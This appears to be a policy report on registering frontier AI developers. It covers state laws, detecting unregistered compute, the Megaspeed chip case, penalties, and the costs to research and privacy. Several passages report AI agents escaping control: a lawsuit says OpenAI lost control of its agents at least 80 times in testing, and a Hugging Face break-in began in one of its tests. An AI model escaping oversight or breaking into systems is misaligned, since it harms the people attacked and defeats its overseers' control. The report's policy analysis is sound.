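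The states have partly achieved this without Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers offer their models across the country. A developer can meet most of the shared duties with one framework and one report per model, and can satisfy all three states by reporting incidents within 72 hours. The Chicago-area Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which suggests that at least these two companies did not expect its differences from the other two laws to be a serious burden.

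Congress could also simplify the system without overriding the states. New York can accept compliance with a federal incident rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict and developers send DIGIT copies of their reports. Illinois will do the same for its whole law, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

A shared standard matters for safety as well as cost. If every developer counted computation and described incidents the same way, officials could combine reports from different companies and notice a problem that each company had seen only once. This argument also applies internationally, since a model trained in California may be in use in Europe on the day of its release.

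Supporters of variety can point to the rules states have already added. If Congress had fixed California's law as the national maximum in late 2025, New York could not have shortened the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and Illinois could not have required audits. Newsom took a similar view when he signed California's audit bills, calling for "sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Variety is especially valuable in testing, where researchers still disagree about which methods work. If the law required one test, developers could train their models to pass it, and any danger the test missed would go unnoticed at every company.

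States can learn from each other's rules only if they publish comparable results. Starting in January 2028, DIGIT will produce a yearly report on incidents, and Illinois must publish its first by January 2029. Both reports will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. They might show whether developers can give useful information within 72 hours, but they will not show which company's tests failed to predict an incident.

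It therefore makes most sense to agree on counting methods, incident definitions and the form of reports, and to let developers use different safety tests as long as they disclose how they ran them. However, a mistake in a shared definition affects everyone who adopts it. All three states use the same definition of an incident, so all three could miss an escaped model that injures nobody. New York could try to correct this first, because Morrison Foerster notes that New York's office can impose further reporting requirements. The office could ask for reports of near misses without a new law, and the other states could copy the rule if the reports proved useful.

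## Finding and penalising developers who do not register

New York's register covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that large can hardly sell access to a frontier model unnoticed. DIGIT, the state office that runs the register, could find most unregistered developers from news reports. It would have more trouble catching a developer that uses its largest model only in-house, or one that falsely claims its training run stayed below 10^26 operations. For those cases, officials need information from sources other than the developer.

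### Where officials could look

The most direct way to find unregistered developers is to check compute providers' records. An official could list the customers that had rented enough chips to train a frontier model and see which were missing from the register. Neither New York's law nor the November 2026 rule on remote access requires providers to hand over such a list for American customers, so the official would first need a legal way to get it. The list would also leave out developers that own their data centres, including some of the largest.

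Records of chip sales can help to find developers who do not register. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed it does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so finishing a training run of 10^26 operations in that time takes about 32,000 H100s, or about 14,000 of the newer B200s. Few companies buy that many chips, and most buy them from Nvidia, so its sales records would be a good place to start. But a sales record identifies only the first buyer, who may resell the chips or rent them out. It also doesn't show whether the buyer used them to train one large model or to run finished models for customers.

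Data centres are hard to hide because they need land, building permits and a great deal of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 32,000 would need about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 average American homes. The local electricity company would know about a new customer of that size long before the site opened. The European Union already makes operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts report their energy use every year, but the reports are about efficiency and don't name the companies that rent the machines. Electricity use doesn't show whether a data centre is training a model or doing other heavy computation, and a 45-megawatt training run would not stand out in one that uses several hundred megawatts. A site with its own gas turbines might barely appear in the grid's records.

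Employees know things that outside records don't show, such as how much computation a run took and whether the company's filing was honest. California's law on frontier developers protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Many employees will still stay silent, because they own shares in the company or fear that no other laboratory would hire them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission encourages financial whistleblowers by paying them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, if these exceed $1 million. A similar scheme would do little to help enforce New York's register, because a developer that failed to file for a whole year would be fined only $365,000.

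None of these sources would prove much alone. But if a utility supplied 60 megawatts to a site, Nvidia had delivered 40,000 chips there and the owner was not on the register, an official would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing. However, the owner might truthfully answer that the chips were running chatbots.

### Checking where the chips are

Much of the work on tracking chips aims to stop smuggling to China, but a record of where chips are would also help officials find large clusters. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening export controls. The Chip Security Act would require it for exported chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted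 a chip. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The bill lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including data centre inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. Company statements are the weakest, since a smuggler could lie. Inspectors can count the chips, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill specifies only "periodic" visits. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can return missing chips or remove forbidden ones before they arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, would prefer random visits like those of nuclear inspectors.

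A signal from the chip can be harder to fake. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a reply comes back to a server in Kuala Lumpur within four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slower reply proves little, because a congested network can also cause a delay.

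In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, also reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

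By early December the bill had a good chance of passing. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia will also inspect some sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not said what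 happens to a customer that refuses it. That is still a small part of the world's supply, since OpenAI alone had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Neither scheme would cover a cluster in Texas, because the bill applies to exported chips and Nvidia's rule applies to foreign neoclouds. They would also show only where a chip is, so a chip that stayed in a Malaysian data centre for five years would pass every check no matter who used it over the network.

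### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to establish who controls a large buyer of chips and what it does with them. The company was spun off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg calculation from trade records cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Even at $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would buy 92,000 chips, almost three times the number of H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations.

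The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 because it suspected some of the chips had gone to China. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the joint statement that Commerce and the Justice Department issued on 16 November 2026. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June they inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges against the company. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

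Singapore's police had opened their own investigation in February 2025. They knew that several companies had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and wanted to find out whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the police could not rely on the companies' declarations and needed records from the countries where the shipments began and ended. Supermicro, the American company that supplied the servers, gave "limited cooperation". The police repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in getting more cooperation from the company, and say they received little help.

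In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence of an offence by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open in November. Some American officials also suspect Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China calls groundless. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion about the allegation. Even if it is true, it would not show where the servers went.

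Even Huang's position was hard to determine. The Straits Times reports that she was a director from March to November 2023, but the joint statement says investigators interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the inspection in June 2025. That executive was Huang. The company says she left in August 2025. An official who checked only the list of directors could have missed the person running the business.

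On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. According to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, an unnamed source said Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in South-East Asia, and had received a claim on some of their assets in return. Corporate filings confirm that Apex holds security over an undisclosed amount of assets belonging to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

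These reports describe Apex as a customer of Megaspeed and a lender to it, but not as an owner. Private developers must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of them on New York's disclosure statement, so a lender like Apex would not have to appear. Yet a company that has paid billions in advance and can claim the machines if the deal fails may have more influence than a 5 per cent shareholder.

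A place on the Entity List is also weaker evidence than a verdict. Officials can add a company if they decide it acts against American security or foreign policy interests, without proving a crime in court. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia while Alibaba used them remotely, many lawyers would have considered the arrangement legal until the rule of November 2026. Shipping the chips to China would have been smuggling, but the import records would look the same in either case.

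The investigation was more than two years old when Megaspeed went on the list. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, according to the New York Times, Commerce's agents had spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating. Two governments had far more information about Megaspeed than any register would have given them, but they still had not established publicly where its chips ended up.

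Chance discoveries are sometimes faster. In October 2026, a report linked 32 restricted Nvidia chips to China Telecom because someone had left a monitoring tool open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). A large training run would need about a thousand times as many chips.

### What a developer risks by not filing

A large frontier developer that operates in New York without a current disclosure statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The same daily penalty applies if it files false information and doesn't correct it. The developer must also pay any share of the state's costs that it owes. For other violations of the RAISE Act, such as failing to report an incident, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright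 Tremaine. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation.

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. The table shows each maximum fine as a share of revenue, in dollars for New York and euros for the EU.

| Maximum penalty | Revenue of 500 million | Revenue of 20 billion |
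|---|---|---|
| New York, one year without filing ($365,000) | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| New York, first other violation ($1 million) | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, repeated violation ($3 million) | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU (3% or €15 million) | 3% | 3% |

New York's daily penalty is so small that filing might not be the cheaper choice. If a developer's share of the state's costs were $2 million a year, it could file and pay that amount. If it stayed silent for a year and DIGIT caught it, it would owe $2,365,000. A company that cared only about money would file only if it thought its chance of getting caught was above about 85 per cent. A well-known developer would almost certainly get caught, and the bad publicity would hurt it more than the fine. An obscure developer is harder to find, so the penalty deters it less.

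The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger sanction than the EU's fines. In New York, the penalties in section 1428 are all financial, so the state would probably have to ask a court to stop an unregistered developer's model.

McKernon and colleagues propose basing fines for failing to register on turnover, because a fixed sum that would ruin a university spin-off would be trivial for a technology giant. For comparison, they cite the $2.3 billion penalty against Pfizer in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, which was 4.6 per cent of its turnover. They also mention Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion after installing software to cheat emissions tests. That case is a warning for an AI registry, because Volkswagen had filed its results with the regulator as the law required, but the results were false.

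### Requiring customers to check

McKernon and colleagues would rely less on fines than on a rule that businesses may use only registered models. American pharmacies must already check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription before dispensing a controlled drug, and some employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Similarly, a phone maker that wanted to build an AI model into its products would look the model up in a public database or check its digital certificate. If the model should have been registered and was not, the phone maker could face a fine based on its own turnover.

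This would spread the work of enforcement, because every business that buys a model would have a reason to check that its developer had registered, whereas a tax authority can audit only as many returns as its own staff can handle. An unregistered developer would lose its largest customers, and that would hurt it far more than a fine of $1,000 a day. McKernon and colleagues propose not prosecuting ordinary members of the public, and giving businesses six to twelve months to learn the rule.

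However, a customer often can't tell whether an unlisted model should be on the list. An insurer, for example, can't measure whether a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26. It could ask the developer for a written guarantee and sue if this turned out to be false, but careful insurers might refuse any model not on the list, including small, exempt ones. The rule would also not affect developers without customers, such as one that uses its model to trade on financial markets, or individuals who run open-weight models at home.

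New York could not adopt the idea with its current register, because a customer who found OpenAI on the list still could not tell whether the company had reported a particular model to the state.

### Federal and constitutional limits

McKernon and colleagues recommended a national registry because they doubted that a state or city would have enough power to enforce one. New York has gone ahead alone, and the federal government may try to stop it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct the national standard he wants. It uses a Justice Department litigation task force, and the government may also withhold federal funding from states. Companies must still obey New York's law unless Congress or a court overrides it, because an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

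Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which made a broad federal ban on state rules less likely. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict than it is. Under such a law, New York's register might survive if Congress did not create a stricter one.

The government or a developer could argue that the filing duties are compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The Supreme Court has generally allowed states to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products. A company's name, address and owners fit this description fairly well. The safety framework and risk assessments are easier to challenge because they require a developer to give opinions on which dangers are serious. In 2024 a federal appeals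 court in California blocked part of a state law that made social media companies report how they treated hate speech and misinformation, partly because it forced them to take positions on disputed subjects. That decision doesn't bind courts in New York. A developer that won a similar argument might still have to register, even if it no longer had to publish a framework.

Another argument is that New York is in effect regulating the whole country, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for one state. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts sometimes strike down state laws that interfere with it. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on the sale of pork that obliged farmers in other states to change how they kept their pigs, partly because the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike. New York's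 law also treats developers the same wherever they are, so the argument looks difficult to win.

A Chinese or French company that has enough revenue and operates a frontier model in New York has to register like an American one, but the state may be unable to collect a fine if the company has no office or bank account in the United States. The EU reduces this problem by making most foreign developers appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a general-purpose model there. Neither New York nor the EU can do much about a developer that trains a model abroad and never offers it in their markets.

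### Enforcement so far

New York's filing duty begins on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet paid a penalty for failing to register. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. The Commission can fine a developer that gives an incomplete or false answer, but a request does not mean it has found a violation.

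The largest case against an AI developer relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and used unfair business practices by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. That could cost OpenAI far more than the $1 million maximum penalty in California's law on frontier developers. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

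The case also shows that officials may get little information even from a company they can easily find. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and will keep sharing information with the state.

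Officials need technical staff to judge such answers. A year before the suit, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) noted. DIGIT's small staff would struggle with an investigation of this size.

American prosecutors have been much more active against chip smugglers. The Commerce and Justice departments said in November that they had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. Smugglers are easier to prosecute than developers who fail to register, because customs declarations and shipping records can show that a chip went to the wrong country. Proving that a developer passed 10^26 operations would require records that the developer keeps.

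### Enforcing rules across borders

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide register of computing hardware that would give international inspectors some of these records. The register would track each advanced chip from the factory to its user, and buyers' identities and the chip's location after sale would be checked. Inspectors could compare the chips in a data centre with its entry in the register and examine logs of the work the chips had done. A large cluster with no entry would be evidence of a violation, even if nobody knew what the owner was training.

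Under the proposal, chips would also have built-in limits. With offline licensing, for example, a chip performs only a set amount of computation before it needs a new digital licence, which an unregistered developer could not get. The proposal compares this to employers withholding income tax from wages, because in both cases officials do not have to find offenders afterwards and collect what they owe.

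Chipmakers object strongly to such controls. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This objection is stronger against offline licensing than against location checks, because a faulty location check would mostly produce wrong reports. With offline licensing, a thief who stole the key for issuing licences could run forbidden chips, and a fault could shut down a hospital's computers along with an illegal training run.

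According to the proposal, some of the hardware controls still need research, and it does not claim that governments are ready to agree to these measures. The proposal would work only if every country that makes advanced chips or hosts large clusters took part. China is developing its own AI chips and could leave them out of the register. The controls could be built into new chips, but inspectors would have to find the millions already in use.

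The proposal is partly modelled on nuclear inspections, in which inspectors can wipe a cloth over equipment and find traces of enriched uranium years after someone used it. A training run leaves no such residue on a chip, so if the logs were gone, an AI inspector might learn only that the chips were there.

Even friendly governments don't always enforce each other's rules. Singapore says it does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, although it prosecutes companies that lie in their declarations. It charged four individuals and companies over server purchases between February 2025 and July 2026. Malaysia has gone further and will tell its data centres not to serve the companies that the US Commerce Department listed alongside Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. A treaty on sharing sales and shipping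 records would be far easier to negotiate than a worldwide system of licensed chips, and would have given Singapore's police a way to get the records they spent more than a year requesting.

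## What registration costs research, open-source work and privacy

A registration law penalizes only developers who break it, but complying is a burden for everyone it covers. Critics worry most about people with little money or influence, such as university researchers, volunteers who publish models for free, and users who can't or won't show a passport. How justified the worry is depends largely on who has to register. A register of the largest developers affects about a dozen companies, while an identity check on a popular chatbot could affect hundreds of millions of people.

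### The cost of filing

By the Commerce Department's own estimate, its 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs would have taken each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year. CCIA (2024), a trade group for computer and communications companies, called quarterly reports too heavy a burden. It asked for one or two reports a year, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. CCIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and a third group, TechNet, all thought the official estimate much too low, according to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

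Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives good reasons to distrust such estimates. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of these estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often rely on an analyst's personal judgement and rarely check their estimates after a rule takes effect.

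Rinehart's own figures are no more reliable. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work under the federal proposal. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He suspects officials underestimate the burden, but one of these estimates is below the official figure and another is close to it. Rinehart also quotes the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year.

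None of these sums is large for a leading developer. At $148 an hour, a rate Rinehart quotes for cybersecurity consultants, 333 hours would cost about $49,000 and 1,140 hours about $169,000. New York requires frontier developers to register if their revenue is above $500 million, and even $815,500 is less than 0.2 per cent of that.

The state laws add to the cost of filling in forms by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, but no developer seems to have published its compliance costs. The extra cost is hard to isolate because the leading companies already had safety frameworks and would have run many of the same tests without the law.

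A rule's total cost can depend more on how many companies it covers than on how many hours each one spends. Economists working for the state of California expected a risk assessment under recent changes to its privacy rules to take a business 120 hours. That is much less than the federal AI reports would have taken, but up to 52,326 businesses might have needed an assessment, at a total first-year cost of as much as $354 million. If 15 AI developers each spent ten times as much as one of those businesses, they would spend about $1 million in total.

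### Whether universities and start-ups would have to register

Training a model with 10^26 operations would cost a university about $174 million if it rented Nvidia H100s for $2.50 an hour each, a plausible market rate, and ran them at 40 per cent of full speed. The training would take about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with its own chips might pay less. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 explainer on California's bill, cites estimates in the high tens of millions of dollars, based on the prices of chips, energy and data centres.

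New York's new AI research centre at Binghamton University has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. If the centre spent all of it on chips, it could afford about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. A $1 million research grant would pay for about 0.6 per cent of a training run at the threshold.

In 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, one of the largest models from universities. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about 6 per cent of the American threshold but 63 per cent of the European one. A model twice the size, trained on the same data, would exceed the EU's threshold.

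Few start-ups come near 10^26 operations either. The clearest exception is xAI, which was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, but *SB 53 FAQs* notes that investors already valued it at $18 billion in early 2024. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* counts five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose revenue and models are large enough for the law's stricter duties to apply. It also claims that no current model passes 10^26 operations, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

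Universities have more reason to worry about rules for biological models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. At the same rental price, that run would cost about $174,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, used more than 20 times that much computation to train Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters, on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The department planned a separate survey for biological models, and its definition of a "company" in the Federal Register could include academic institutions and research centres. Trump revoked the order before reporting became a regular duty for university biologists, but a future rule with the same threshold would affect them.

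### New York's exemption for colleges

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026). It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's universities shared computing power, and a related institute. Columbia University could therefore train a frontier model for research without filing anything. The exemption would probably not cover Columbia if it then sold access to the model.

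The exemption does not mention universities elsewhere or independent non-profit laboratories. A large university might also have enough revenue to count as a large developer under the law. Stanford, for example, takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, donations, research contracts and other sources. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and operated it in New York, it would seem to need a disclosure statement like OpenAI's. A small non-profit laboratory would have less to file, because its revenue would be too low to put it on the register.

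Before Governor Hochul signed the original bill, critics argued that it would damage research in the state. amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, an opinion article, called the bill well intentioned but misguided. One concern was collaboration between universities and companies. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's note from January 2026, said that a college would lose its exemption if it later transferred intellectual property rights to a commercial entity. The final section has no such condition, but a company that trains a model with a university still gets no exemption of its own.

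The EU exempts research more broadly. Its AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, wherever the researcher works. A university that published its model for businesses to use would have trouble claiming this exemption. New York could exempt research by any university or non-profit laboratory until it offers the model to the public. The register would lose almost nothing today, because nearly all of these institutions are far below the threshold. But exempt institutions should still have to report incidents, since a model can escape from a university's test as easily as from a company's.

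For most academics, the price of chips is a much larger obstacle than registration. California has tried to give them more computing power, as well as keeping small developers out of its stricter rules. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The plan is due by January 2027, but the state still has to find the money to build the cluster.

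### Open models and the concentration of power

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches AI development, made an influential argument against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm, so a developer that had to prove its model safe would keep the weights private and offer the public only a restricted service.

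Only the company's staff would still have the full model, so only they could fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build better models. Howard expects their advantage over outsiders to grow with each generation. Powerful people would then try to steal the weights or take over the company or the licensing board. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe could leave a few companies more powerful than any state.

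Howard also doubts that governments could enforce a limit on training. People can combine ordinary gaming computers over the internet, as volunteers have done for scientific projects such as Folding@home. Officials would have to monitor personal computers to stop them. Howard would instead regulate risky uses of AI and make people disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

Supporters of high thresholds can reply that a developer can file its details with a register and still publish its model's weights. Howard's argument about power is therefore much stronger against a licence than against a register, although he could fairly object that a government with a list of developers could more easily demand licences later.

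His point about gaming computers is weaker for a training run of 10^26 operations. A fast gaming card can do about 1.6 × 10^14 operations a second. If slow home connections limited each card to 10 per cent of that speed, a 90-day run would need about 800,000 cards. An open project could perhaps recruit that many volunteers, but hardly in secret.

Howard argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so it is a counterexample unless he would count testing a model as using it.

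High compute thresholds exempt most open-source developers from registration. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the operations in the American threshold, and a volunteer who fine-tunes a model at home uses far fewer. But Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds might both miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first criticism has held up better so far, but the second will matter more as computing gets cheaper and open projects pass a fixed threshold.

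Open projects could have trouble meeting some of the duties. A company that runs its model on its own platform can check the logs after an incident, but a project that has published its weights can't see what other people do with them and may first hear of an incident from the news. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline partly allows for this, since it would normally start only when the project learned of the incident. A duty to shut a model down would be impossible to meet once people had downloaded copies.

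Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months. The gap in cyber capabilities was longer in October, at six or seven months. So far, the public has not had to wait long for models it can download and study, and the division Howard feared is less severe than he expected. But these comparisons leave out the models that companies keep for their own use, which he thought would be the most powerful.

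A short gap also makes restrictions on open weights harder to justify. If the United States alone stopped its developers from publishing models, people could still download Chinese ones, and American researchers would depend more on foreign companies. Four months can be enough to repair some of the software flaws that a new model can exploit, but not to prepare for a new biological threat. A register may help officials use that time well if it gives them early notice of upcoming models, but they would learn little from a list of companies that already publish their models.

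### Researchers who cannot get access

Independent researchers test whether models are as safe as their developers claim. Their requests can look like misuse, because testing whether a model will help make a nerve agent means asking it to. Klyman found that strict enforcement of developers' rules can keep researchers out, and that developers also use these rules to exclude competitors.

In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he opened another account. Facebook had done something similar in 2021, when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying that their methods broke its privacy rules. A strict identity check would have made it harder for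 Southen to return and keep investigating a real problem.

Some current rules exclude independent researchers without banning anyone. OpenAI gives its most permissive cyber models almost only to organisations, so a skilled person working alone will usually not qualify. A small research group may lack the registration papers a company has. Anthropic does not serve customers in China, so a foreign student who goes home to Beijing for the summer could lose access to Claude.

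Other people have no official proof of identity. The World Bank has estimated their number at about 850 million. A migrant without legal status may have a valid foreign passport but be afraid to upload it. These people would lose little if only the advanced hacking tools required a document, but much more under a law like the GUARD Act, which would make every American chatbot user prove their age.

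In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue them. Under a technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for that work. The company could let universities or other independent bodies choose the researchers, or let suspended researchers appeal. Hundreds of researchers and other supporters signed an open letter calling for these protections.

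Criminals could pose as researchers, as some of the fraudsters who collected Claude's answers did. An independent body could reduce this risk by checking a researcher's past work, employer or references, and could accept evidence other than a passport. It should also be able to approve people without an employer, because the scheme would otherwise exclude many of the people it was meant to help.

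The EU already does something similar for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must give certain data to researchers whom a national regulator has approved. A law on AI platforms could do the same, so that a company would not decide alone who may look for faults in its products. This would be most useful if it covered the models that a company offers only to vetted customers, because outsiders otherwise know little about how dangerous those models are.

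### What a stolen register would reveal

If a platform also kept its users' conversations, a register could link each conversation to a named person. A thief might learn who had asked about an abortion, a mental illness or how to leave a violent husband. A government could demand the same records and use them against journalists or political opponents. People who feared this might stop asking such questions even if nobody misused the records.

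Companies don't always keep identity documents safe. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord announced that hackers had broken into an outside company's customer service system and might have taken images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent them to appeal against decisions about their age. Governments have also failed to protect reports they receive from companies. A US Treasury official leaked thousands of confidential reports on bank customers to BuzzFeed News, which shared them with other journalists and joined them in publishing the findings in 2020. The leak exposed serious failures by banks, but the reports also covered people who had not been convicted of a crime.

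Registers of training runs put fewer people at risk, but their contents can be very valuable. If a developer filed its plans six months ahead, a rival that stole the filing would know how large the next model would be and roughly when to expect it. A spy could learn who held the weights and how well the company protected them. Someone who knew that a developer was about to order 100,000 chips could profit by buying the chipmaker's shares. The department called the information "extremely sensitive" in 2024 and asked the public how to store it.

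Developers have already objected to less detailed disclosures. California's AB 2013 requires them to publish a summary of their training data. Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* reports that xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to disclose proprietary data sets. A confidential register would answer part of this objection, because rivals could not read it unless it leaked.

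Better designs can reduce how much a leak exposes. For user checks, a government office or bank could verify someone's passport once and give them a signed digital credential. They could then prove to a platform that they are a real adult without revealing their name or date of birth. The credential could produce a different permanent code for each platform, so that a platform could keep out users it had banned, but two platforms could not match codes to track someone across both.

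This protects privacy but makes investigations harder. A platform that found a serious crime would not know the user's name, so police would have to ask the issuer, which could identify the user only if it had kept a record linking the code to the person. A verified person could also lend or sell the credential. The design therefore suits age checks better than controlling access to a model that can plan a cyberattack.

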